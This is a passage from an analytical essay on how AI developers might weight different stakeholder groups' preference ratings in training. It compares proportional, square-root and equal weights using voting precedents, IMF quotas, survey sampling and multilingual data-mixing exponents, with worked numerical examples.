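In AI training, the shared part of a group's ratings includes everything its members agree on, even if outsiders agree too. Suppose 30 per cent of the variation in ratings reflects quality that everyone recognises, 2 per cent reflects tastes specific to the rater's group, and 68 per cent is personal taste and error. The intraclass correlation is then 32 per cent and the crossover is at about two people, even though the groups hardly differ.

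The 2 per cent matters because, if groups had no tastes of their own, every set of positive weights would favour the same answers.

Pairwise comparisons offer a simple way to estimate the agreement within a group. If the two answers appear in random order, so that neither position has an advantage, then:

correlation between two raters = 2 × (share of comparisons on which they agree) − 1

An intraclass correlation of 1 per cent therefore means that two members of a group agree 50.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Actual raters agree far more often. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the workers who supplied the training comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. That corresponds to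 a correlation of about 45 per cent, which puts the crossover at roughly one person.

Those workers were screened contractors following common instructions, and some of the answers they compared were plainly bad. Members of the public would probably agree less, particularly about politics or religion. Even so, differences between countries, age groups or political camps set a minimum for the agreement within them. Suppose that half of the groups prefer the first of two answers by some majority, and the other half prefer the second by the same majority. Even if members have nothing else in common, the results are:

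| Support for the first answer in the two halves | Intraclass correlation | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 24 people |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 99 people |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 0.01% | 9,999 people |

For groups of a million people, the square-root term would be larger only if this gap were below a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for ordinary surveys to detect.

To estimate how much of the variation each kind of group accounts for, researchers need many people with known backgrounds to rate the same answers. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries and details about each person. But participants mostly rated answers in conversations they had started themselves, so ratings may differ between countries because people asked different questions.

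Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, is better suited to the purpose because it covers five countries and, for some prompts, many people compared the same answers. A gap between two countries' average ratings would not be enough, because raters in one country may give every answer a higher score, and that difference disappears when a developer subtracts each group's mean.

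The exact figure matters most when a developer has only a small sample of each group. With n raters picked at random from a group of N people, the weights that equalise influence on rescaled averages are:

weight proportional to N × √(t + s/n)

In OpenAI's consultation on model behaviour, about a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other 18 countries. If a developer rescaled each country's average, the weight each country needed would depend on how alike its raters were. A country with 37 raters would need three times as much weight per inhabitant as the United States if raters within a country had nothing in common, and 1.7 times as much at an intraclass correlation of 1 per cent. At the level of agreement among InstructGPT's raters, it would need only about 1 per cent more, so weights proportional to population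 would be almost exactly right.

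## Whether stakeholder groups resemble member states

Every weighting formula requires a list of groups and a population for each. The EU can take both from official records, but a developer weighting stakeholder groups first has to decide what the groups are, who belongs to them and what to count. Those decisions can change the weights as much as the choice of exponent does.

### Groups without a population

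The seven stakeholder groups in *The Last Vote* are democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. A headcount makes sense for only some of these. A regulator may employ 500 people, but it acts for the whole public, so its staff size has little to do with how much say it should have. When a group is made up of organisations, its size also depends on what the developer counts. Bachmann and colleagues' hypothetical chatbot for secondary-school pupils has eight institutions among its stakeholders. If each has 2,500 staff and 20,000 students, the group's size is 8 counting institutions, 20,000 counting staff or 160,000 counting students, and the square root is about 3, 141 or 400.

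*The Last Vote* avoids the problem by leaving size out. It gives each group a score and makes the group's weight proportional to e^score:

score = fit with the framework's risk model + β × expertise + γ × impact

The multiplier γ ranges from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities. If two groups both have an impact of 1 and differ only in γ, a group with a γ of 2.0 gets 3.3 times the weight of one with a γ of 0.8. The weights are meant for judging the severity of AI incidents, but a developer could use the same method in training. However, a group's impact can't be looked up like Malta's population, and the paper gives no derivation for the ranges.

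If a developer has to rely on rough headcounts, a lower exponent reduces the effect of errors in them. Overestimating a group's size by a factor of four makes its weight, relative to the other groups, four times as large as it should be under proportional weights and twice as large under square-root weights, but has no effect under equal weights. This is a reasonable argument for the square root when the groups are hard to count, although it is unrelated to Penrose's.

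### Overlapping members and movable boundaries

EU population statistics assign each resident to one member state, but stakeholder groups overlap. A blind teacher with a child at school might belong to three of them. Someone who belongs to both A and D counts twice as much as someone who belongs only to A under proportional weights, and five times as much under square-root weights. A developer can fix this for proportional weights by counting the person as half a member of each group, but under square-root weights that person still counts about 2.5 times as much as someone only in A. Shared members also make the groups' opinions correlated, whereas Penrose assumed that groups decide independently.

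The developer also draws the boundaries. If it splits A into four groups of 16, each has a square-root weight of 4, so their combined weight is 16 instead of 8. Their share of the total rises from 44.4 to 61.5 per cent, although no one's views have changed. Under proportional weights, the same people have 64 per cent however the developer divides them. In general, splitting a group into k equal parts multiplies its combined weight by k^(1 − exponent), while overestimating its size by a factor of k multiplies its weight by k^exponent. A lower exponent therefore reduces the effect of headcount errors but increases the effect of arbitrary boundaries.

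States could gain from splitting too, but the law makes it difficult. Under the US Constitution, a state can divide only if its legislature and Congress agree. Congress did, however, admit Dakota Territory as two states in 1889, which gave its inhabitants four senators instead of two.

A developer can redraw its stakeholder categories without anyone's permission. *The Last Vote* has two versions of its seven groups. The main text includes international partners and leaves out regulators, while the appendix that sets the weights does the opposite. *The Last Vote* also states that it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives of a community. Someone has to decide, for example, whether blind and deaf users are one affected community or two, and with any exponent below 1, that choice also changes how much weight disabled people get.

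### Extra votes as the price of agreement

The states that negotiated the political precedents could refuse to join, and the rules reflect what it took to persuade them. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, several delegations objected to giving five powers a veto in the Security Council. US Senator Tom Connally told them that if they defeated the veto, they would go home without a Charter.

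Macé and Treibich (2018) quote this speech in *On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* and work out how the power to refuse changes the best voting rule. In their example, five countries repeatedly consider embargoes on tax havens, which work only if all five take part. Country 1 favours an embargo a third of the time. It gains 1 point from an embargo it wants and loses 2 from one it doesn't. Each of the others favours an embargo two thirds of the time, and gains 2 points from one it wants and loses 1 from one it doesn't. The table shows the average gain per proposal.

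| Rule | Country 1 | Each of the other four | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No union, so each country decides for itself | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each, simple majority | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for country 1, simple majority | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes for country 1, two-thirds majority | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

Giving each country one vote produces the highest total, but country 1 would be worse off and stay out. With three votes, country 1 is no worse off than it would be alone, so it can agree to join. If countries can also ignore decisions they dislike, country 1 also needs a veto, which the two-thirds majority gives it. The extra votes go to the country that likes embargoes least, regardless of its size.

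When countries differ only in population, the smallest ones need the extra votes. The best rule is then a simple majority with these weights:

weight = population or a fixed floor, whichever is larger

*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* presents this result as a reason for guaranteeing small groups a minimum representation. To apply it to the four groups, suppose that each joint decision matters e times as much to people as the same decision made by their group alone. A group then gains from joining if:

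e × chance that its delegate decides the outcome > 1

With proportional weights, the delegates of B, C and D never cast the deciding vote, so these groups would stay out however large e was. A floor of 22 points per group gives B, C and D 66 points together, against 64 for A. The winning combinations are then the same as under square-root weights. Each small group casts the deciding vote a quarter of the time, and all three gain from joining if e is above four. Consent can therefore justify the same outcome as Penrose's weights without assuming that people vote as if tossing coins.

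The argument depends on what happens if a group refuses to take part. When a small state refuses, the union may fail or go ahead without it, but the state keeps control of its own affairs. A stakeholder group that refuses usually gets a model that the developer trained without its input.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements by how much power a developer or government has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0, the developer or government decides alone. At level 1, it asks the public for recommendations and interprets them as it likes. The public's decisions are binding only from level 3 up. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* project, a roughly representative sample of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles in training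 a deployed model. The participants could decline to answer, but they could not stop Anthropic from training either model.

At levels 0 and 1, no group needs extra votes as a reason to join, because any weight is better than being left out. The best weights in Macé and Treibich's model then match what each group has at stake. If the decisions matter equally to everyone, those weights are proportional to population.

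Some groups can refuse to cooperate. A government can ban a product, and speakers of a rare language can withhold recordings that a developer needs. Extra weight might be a fair exchange for their cooperation, but it would go to the groups that could refuse most credibly, which might well be large.

### Can a bargained rule be fair?

A defender of the precedents can reply that bargaining is a test of fairness. Each party looked after its own interests and could have refused, yet all of them preferred the rule to no agreement. Weights that a developer invents alone haven't passed that test. The parties to a constitution also don't know which questions will come up later, so they have some reason to choose a rule they could accept even when outvoted.

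Economic theory offers some support. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that if an agreement meets a few plausible conditions, including equal treatment of parties in identical positions, it must be the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. Macé and Treibich report that this method also produces weighted voting, in which the countries that gain least from cooperating get the most weight relative to their stakes.

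But Nash's solution takes as given what each party would have without a deal. If two people can divide £100 only by agreeing, and neither gets anything otherwise, each gets £50. If one would have £40 without a deal, that person gets £70 and the other gets £30. The second division is fair only if the person with the £40 was entitled to that advantage. The bargain of 1787 has the same weakness, and it also bound enslaved people who had no part in making it.

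The states' consent does not carry over to stakeholder groups. Malta's agreement to a rule for the European Parliament gives the members of D no reason to accept that rule for a chatbot. A developer who admires how the states reached their compromises would do better to copy the procedure, by letting the groups negotiate their own weights and committing itself to the result. The outcome would still favour groups with skilled negotiators or good alternatives to a deal, and *The Last Vote* lists domination by well-resourced participants as an unsolved problem.

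### Weights by stake or contribution

Some international organisations don't use population at all. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives each member a quota based on its position in the world economy. The quota determines a member's votes, its access to loans and the most it must contribute (IMF, 2023, *IMF Quotas*). The IMF calculates a guideline for the quota from a country's GDP (50 per cent), its openness to international payments (30 per cent), the variability of its receipts and capital flows (15 per cent) and its reserves (5 per cent).

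The formula then raises the result to the power 0.95. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, describes this as a way to reduce the spread between members. The IMF also helps small members by dividing about 5 per cent of all votes, called "basic votes", equally among members. If the four groups' economic shares matched their population shares, these two adjustments would give A 60.3 per cent of the votes, B and C 17.1 each, and D 5.5, which is half of D's square-root weight.

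In 2006, the IMF's members agreed to increase the basic votes so that low-income countries had an adequate voice. They also agreed to protect the basic votes' share of the total. A fixed number of basic votes makes up a smaller share each time quotas rise.

Such a system would appeal to a developer because it works for groups without a population, but "stake" can mean either what a group contributes or what it stands to lose. The IMF's formula combines the two, since GDP and reserves indicate how much a country can contribute, while variability indicates how likely it is to need help. Forethought notes that developing countries complain of being under-represented and blame this for overly strict loan conditions. The countries that provide most of the money have most of the votes on the terms borrowers must accept.

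Weighting by contribution would have a similar effect in AI training, favouring paying customers and companies that supply data over people who never use a model but whose employer or doctor does. Barberà and Jackson's welfare argument supports the other meaning, because their weights depend on how much people gain or lose from a decision. Suppose that a model's answers about a disability matter five times as much to each member of D as to anyone else. D's weight on those answers would rise from 4 to 17.2 per cent, and A's would fall from 64 to 55.2 per cent. D would have more weight than under the square root, but only on that subject, and anyone could use evidence to dispute the reason for it.

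Measuring stakes doesn't end bargaining, though. The IMF's formula only guides its members. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, which gives the United States alone a veto, and no member's quota can change without its consent. According to a 2003 IMF paper, members had found it easier to shift quota shares when the same package offered something to those whose shares fell.

The IMF's current quota formula dates from 2008, and members still dispute it. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies, again demanded a stronger voice, citing their growing share of world output (Al-Monitor, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026). The IMF is exploring a new formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection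 for small members (The Rio Times, *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform*, October 2026).

### Unequal votes on how AI should behave

Two experiments have tested unequal voting power in decisions about AI. Both used Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a model's behaviour with a chatbot and with one another, then vote on how to change it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two voting methods. In weighted voting, people divide tokens among the options and each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, four tokens count as two votes and 16 count as four. Within each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20 per cent of participants held 80 per cent of them, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

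With the 20/80 split, each favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Under weighted voting, the favoured fifth cast 80 per cent of the votes. If everyone spreads their tokens in the same way, quadratic voting reduces each favoured participant's advantage from 16 times to 4 times, and the favoured fifth's share of the votes to 50 per cent.

In Sharma, Kwon and colleagues' *Inclusive.AI*, 183 people, including blind users and people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, considered how an image generator should respond to a prompt about a nurse helping a CEO. In the first round, with 102 participants, the voting method affected how people divided their tokens. Under quadratic voting, the share given to the option of using additional information about the user fell by 11 percentage points. Unequal voting power had no detectable effect (p = 0.63). The researchers call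 the effect of unequal power among blind users significant, but the p-value was 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues repeated the design with 114 Americans, who discussed GPT-4's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that participants gave to each option and their average satisfaction with the voting process on a five-point scale. The published percentages do not quite add up to 100.

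| | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 8.1 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 11.9 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal power | 11.9 | 39.4 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14.0 | 40.4 | 18.8 | 24.2 | 3.93 |

The four options always came in the same order. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the favoured participants influenced the outcome, because the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions was smaller under the 20/80 split. It shrank by only two to five points, which could easily be chance with at most 30 people in each condition.

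These averages also don't show how giving some people more votes directly affects the result, because they count every participant's division of tokens equally, whether the person held many tokens or few. They measure only whether people vote differently when power is unequal. In the image experiment, participants in all four conditions of the first round gave the largest average share to tracking users' preferences, yet Sharma and colleagues report that different set-ups produced different winners. The favoured fifth only stood in for early adopters and were not a community with its own interests, so neither experiment tests whether extra weight protects a small group.

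The experiments are more informative about whether people accept unequal votes. In the debate experiment, equal power raised ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points out of five. So participants noticed the inequality, but they did not necessarily resent it, since satisfaction was highest in one of the 20/80 conditions. Some participants in both experiments had a more basic doubt about whether developers would act on the vote.

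## The rules compared on one training decision

A developer who has chosen the groups and a weighting rule can apply the weights in two places: the sample (how many people or examples to take from each group) and the training objective (how much each group's score counts). Weights in either place can affect the result, so a developer who loses track of one may train a model on weights that nobody chose.

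### Sampling weights and objective weights

Suppose that a developer collects about 1,000 ratings in square-root proportions: 444 from A, 222 each from B and C, and 111 from D. If every rating counts the same in one pooled total, A has 44.4 per cent of the weight. Now suppose that the developer also multiplies each rating by the square root of its group's population, N, thinking that this is how to apply square-root weights. The two factors multiply:

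group's weight in the pooled total = number of ratings × weight of each rating, which is proportional to √N × √N = N

A is back at 64 per cent and D at 4, so the weights are proportional. The developer can avoid this by averaging the ratings within each group first. More raters then make a group's average more accurate without giving the group more influence, which depends only on the weights in the objective.

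Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that sampling and weighting are interchangeable in principle. To imitate a sampling plan with data in their original proportions, a developer multiplies each example by:

multiplier = group's share under the sampling plan / group's original share

For square-root sampling, the multiplier is 0.69 in A and 2.78 in D. Sampling and multipliers would change the model identically if every training step used all the data. Real steps use small batches, and multipliers make them more erratic because D's examples appear rarely but count heavily when they do. Li and colleagues tested this on translation from English, with 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The size of the training steps had a variance of 2.25 with multipliers and 0.62 with sampling. The model learned faster with sampling but was more prone to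 overfitting, in which a model memorises its few Romanian sentences and gets worse at new ones. With enough training, both methods reached the same performance.

### The statistical case for oversampling small groups

Statisticians often sample small groups more than proportionally, for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose 1,000 people each score two versions of a model, and the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every group. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error from asking a sample rather than everyone.

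| Sample from A / B / C / D | Error for A | Error for B or C | Error for D | Error for the total with proportional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 / 160 / 160 / 40 (proportional) | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.0095 |
| 444 / 222 / 222 / 111 (square-root) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.0102 |
| 250 each (equal) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.0129 |

Square-root sampling reduces the error for D by 40 per cent and increases the error for the total by only 8 per cent. The total still weights each group by its population, so D's larger sample gives it no extra weight.

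National statistical offices have a general formula for this compromise. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, applies power allocation, which M. D. Bankier proposed in 1988:

sample from a group proportional to size^q × (standard deviation / mean)

When q is 1 and size is measured by the total being estimated, the formula gives the most accurate national figure. When q is 0, every region's figure is about equally accurate. Bankier recommended a q of 0.3 or 0.5.

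The formula comes from minimising the sum of the groups' squared relative errors, each multiplied by size^(2q). At q = 0.5 the multiplier is the group's size, so if size means headcount, each group's squared relative error counts once per member. The square root appears because each additional rater improves a group's estimate by less than the last. Someone who believes in one person, one vote can therefore favour sample sizes proportional to the square root of headcount and still insist on proportional weights in the objective.

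When a sample over-represents a group, the estimate must be corrected afterwards. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher wants to estimate a state average from measurements at two clinics. A sample that matched the state would have 125 people from one group and 375 from the other. For the same budget, the best plan collects about 228 from the first group and 348 from the second. This raises the smaller group's share of the sample from 25 to 40 per cent, so the researcher should replace the plain average with an estimator that accounts for the mismatch.

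Power allocation doesn't always help. In *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, Keto and Pahkinen (2017) simulated surveys of apartment prices in 14 Finnish districts, with 112 apartments in each sample. The table gives typical errors as percentages of the true figures.

| Allocation | Porvoo: sample and error | Helsinki: sample and error | Average error over districts | National error |
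|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2; 19.8% | 7; 23.2% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 6; 14.8% | 14; 16.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Equal | 8; 13.4% | 8; 21.9% | 16.5% | 6.1% |

Power allocation improved the price estimates for Porvoo, the smallest district, and Helsinki, where apartments varied widely in size, but on average the district estimates were slightly worse. Keto and Pahkinen estimated each district's prices with a model that also used data from the other districts, whereas Bankier designed the method for surveys that estimate each region from its own sample. A developer who fits one reward model to several groups also uses data from some groups to inform estimates for others, and may gain less from oversampling than the simple calculation for D suggests.

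International school tests apply equal weights at the later stage, after the pupils have taken the test. *IERI Monograph Volume 05 Technical Notes* explains that analysts rescale pupils' weights so that each country contributes equally to estimates such as question difficulty. These are called senate weights because, like seats in the US Senate, they ignore population. In the 2015 data from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, they add up to 5,000 for every country, according to IHSN's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2015* (2019). DataFirst's *SENATE WEIGHT (SENWGT)* lists a variable of the same name for TIMSS, a test of mathematics and science. Equal weights make sense for calibrating a test that has to work in every country, but they would make little sense for calculating how well the world's pupils can read.

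### Exponents in multilingual training

Developers of multilingual models have the same problem with text. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), sampling by word count would have made English 94.3 per cent of the training text for eleven languages. The usual remedy is temperature sampling:

share of a language = n^(1/τ) / (sum of n^(1/τ) over all languages)

Here n is the amount of text in the language and τ is the temperature, so the exponent is 1/τ. Google's mT5, from the early 2020s, used a temperature of 3.33, or an exponent of 0.3. By Li and colleagues' figures, its data had 2,733 times as much English text as Swahili, but English got only about eleven times as large a share of the training.

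An exponent of 0.3 is still common. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses it for up to 200 languages, and *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) uses it for 104. Some developers change the exponent during training. In *mmBERT* (2025), Marone, Weller and colleagues lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3 as they increased the number of languages from 60 to 110 and finally 1,833. They wanted to avoid training on the same scarce text more than about five times. Li and colleagues raise it instead, starting at 0.2 to learn the small languages quickly and switching to 1 before the model overfits.

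*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages and compares several sampling exponents. With proportional sampling, the model got 26.4 per cent of characters wrong in languages with little data. Sampling all languages and all data sources equally reduced that to 21.1 per cent, and even the languages with the most data improved slightly. But equal sampling did worse on some sets of noisier recordings. The developers chose exponents of 0.25 for languages and 0.5 for data sources, which gave an error rate of 23.1 per cent.

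Other experiments favour proportional sampling. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) kept English at 40 per cent of the text and divided the rest among 25 to 400 languages. Models scored 49 to 50 per cent on English tests when the other languages kept their natural proportions, and 42 to 44 per cent with an exponent of 0.3. They say this is partly because English benefits from related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, which lose share when the exponent falls. They also found that oversampling the smallest languages adds a lot of noisy text, and they recommend cleaning that text instead of rebalancing it.

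*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports tests of exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 on a small model. The lower exponent helped the languages with little text and hurt most of those with a lot. The developers decided against oversampling because they were "more concerned with the high-resource languages". They deserve credit for stating this choice about whom to serve.

A low exponent does not have to express a preference for small languages. In the standard formula that Dag and colleagues build on, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data shrinks as 1/D^β, where D is the amount of training text. Suppose that this applies to each language separately, with the same constants, and that a developer weights languages by their number of speakers. The total error is then smallest when:

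training text for a language proportional to speakers^(1 / (1 + β))

If β is 0.3, the exponent is 0.77, even though every speaker counts equally. The calculation assumes unlimited text in every language. In practice, small languages run out of text, and in Dag and colleagues' formula, each repetition of the same text adds less value than the one before.

These exponents are poor precedents for weighting people's preferences. They apply to quantities of text or recorded speech, not to people, and the relative sizes of languages can depend on the unit used. *Latent Core Tokenizer* measures languages in bytes, and in the usual encoding a Hindi letter takes three bytes while an unaccented English letter takes one. Developers also leave the sampling uncorrected because they want more of the model's training to go to small languages. With preferences, an uncorrected sample would change whose preferences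 prevail.

### Choosing between two policies

Suppose that training could produce either of two output policies, X and Y, which are two ways for the finished model to behave. The groups give them these average scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy Y | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Difference (X − Y) | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Group A prefers policy X, and the other three groups prefer policy Y by larger amounts. The next table shows the training objective for each policy under each rule. Figures are comparable only within a row.

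| Rule | A's weight | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 64.0% | 0.648 | 0.628 | X |
| Exponent of 0.9 | 60.4% | 0.631 | 0.625 | X |
| Floor of 10 points | 60.0% | 0.620 | 0.620 | tie |
| Base share of 5 points | 56.2% | 0.608 | 0.620 | Y |
| Cap of 50 points | 50.0% | 0.589 | 0.619 | Y |
| Square-root | 44.4% | 0.556 | 0.611 | Y |
| Equal | 25.0% | 0.450 | 0.588 | Y |

Out of every 100 people, 64 lose 0.15 each if the developer chooses Y, a total of 9.6. Another 32 gain 0.20 each and four gain 0.30 each, a total of 7.6. Under proportional weights, the developer therefore chooses X, but the margin is small, and a modest increase in the small groups' weights reverses the choice.

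To find the exponent at which the choice flips, set A's advantage from X equal to the other groups' disadvantage:

0.15 × 64^q = 0.20 × 16^q + 0.20 × 16^q + 0.30 × 4^q

Dividing by 4^q and writing z for 4^q gives 0.15z² − 0.4z − 0.3 = 0. The positive solution is z = 3.28, so q is about 0.86. The result is X for exponents above that and Y for lower ones. With a base share, the choice changes at about 3.2 points per group. With a cap, it changes when the cap holds A below about 58 per cent.

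The square-root rule's exponent of 0.5 is therefore well below the flip point, and a developer unsure whether to use 0.4 or 0.6 would reach the same decision with either. The choice between 0.8 and 0.9 does matter, because the flip point lies between them. Gelman and colleagues' two estimates for American elections, 0.84 and 0.9, also fall on either side of it, although they apply to bloc votes rather than average scores.

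Errors in the scores also move the flip point. With the square-root sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of A's difference is 0.014. If the true difference were one standard error above or below 0.15, the flip would come at 0.80 or 0.92. X's lead of 0.020 under proportional weights is only about twice its standard error.

The sampling plan could determine whether the objective favours X or Y without anyone noticing. The objective would favour Y if the developer pooled the square-root sample without correcting it, and X if the developer corrected it.

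Y may seem fairer mainly because X leaves D at 0.20. A developer concerned about that can keep proportional weights and combine the scores with a power mean. At p = 0, Y scores 0.627 and X scores 0.606.

Square-root weights are no substitute for a power mean when the large group fares badly. Suppose one policy gives A 0.40 and everyone else 0.80, while another gives A 0.55 and everyone else 0.60. The second policy scores higher under proportional weights, 0.568 to 0.544, but the first scores higher under square-root weights, 0.622 to 0.578, even though it gives the lowest score to A, which has almost two thirds of the people.

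### Applying a double majority

Neither X nor Y wins a double majority, because group A, with 64 per cent of the people, prefers X and the other three groups prefer Y. The developer needs a default for such cases, and an obvious one is to keep the model as it was before this training.

Once there is a default, each policy can face it separately. The result depends on how well the earlier model already served each group:

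| Scores of the earlier model (A / B / C / D) | Groups that prefer X to it | Groups that prefer Y to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.45 | A | all four | Y passes |
| 0.70 / 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.30 | A, B and C | B, C and D | X passes |
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.10 | all four | all four | both pass |

In the second case, the earlier model already suited A well, so A can block Y. B and C accept X because it is slightly better for them than the earlier model. If the developer trained the earlier model mainly on A's ratings, the double majority protects that advantage. In the third case, the earlier model was poor for everyone, so both policies pass and the developer still has to choose between them. A model with little training is likely to be a default of this kind. The developer has to choose the default before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards would let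 the developer pick the winner.

The developer must also decide how to count the people. If it counts each group's whole population towards the option that group prefers, as the EU Council does, X gets 64 per cent. But if 60 per cent of A's members and 20 per cent of everyone else prefer X, only 45.6 per cent of all the people prefer it. Y then wins the count of people as well as the count of groups, and no default is needed. A developer with individual ratings can check this.

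A variant avoids deadlock by turning the two tests into two totals. The developer calculates each policy's score with proportional weights and with equal group weights, takes the lower of the two, and chooses the policy for which this lower figure is highest:

| | Proportional weights | Equal group weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.648 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Policy Y | 0.628 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

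Y wins clearly. The variant needs no default and, unlike a count of yes and no votes, reflects how much each group gains or loses. But it gives no group a veto, so A, with 64 per cent of the people, cannot block Y as it could under a double majority.

The variant is also less of a compromise than it looks, because both policies serve A best, so equal weights give the lower total for each and alone decide the outcome. The proportional total would decide if the policies served A worst. The variant therefore favours small groups when they do worse than the large one, and counts people equally when the large group does worse. In the example where A fares badly, it selects the policy that raises A from 0.40 to 0.55, with a total of 0.568 against 0.544, whereas square-root weights favoured the other policy.

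### What a developer should publish

Checking such a decision requires the exponent and any base share, floor or cap. The exponent is clearer than the temperature, because researchers use the symbol τ for both. Marone and colleagues' τ of 0.3, an exponent, and Foroutan and colleagues' τ of 3.3, a temperature, describe almost the same sampling. The developer should also say where the weights apply, how many people were in each group's sample, and whether the calculation corrects for that sampling.

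The list of groups matters as much as the exponent. If the developer splits A into four groups of 16 per cent, each with A's scores, the decision under square-root weights changes from Y to X, by 0.631 to 0.623, and the flip point falls from 0.86 to 0.29. X also wins a double majority, since four of the seven groups now prefer it. A developer who uses anything but proportional weights should therefore explain its choice of group boundaries, and preferably fix them before collecting ratings.

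Each group's scores also belong in the report, because some groups can lose even when the total is good. Dag and colleagues added languages to a model and found that, after they restored its average performance, it did worse on many of the original languages than before.

Finally, the developer should say which changes to the weights or groups would reverse the decision. For the choice between X and Y, it could do this in a few sentences. It would report that it used square-root weights on four groups, with no floor or cap, and corrected for the sampling. It would add that Y won by 0.611 to 0.556, and that X would have won with any exponent above about 0.86, or if A had counted as four groups. A reader who thinks everyone should count equally could then see that the weights changed the outcome and ask the developer to defend them.
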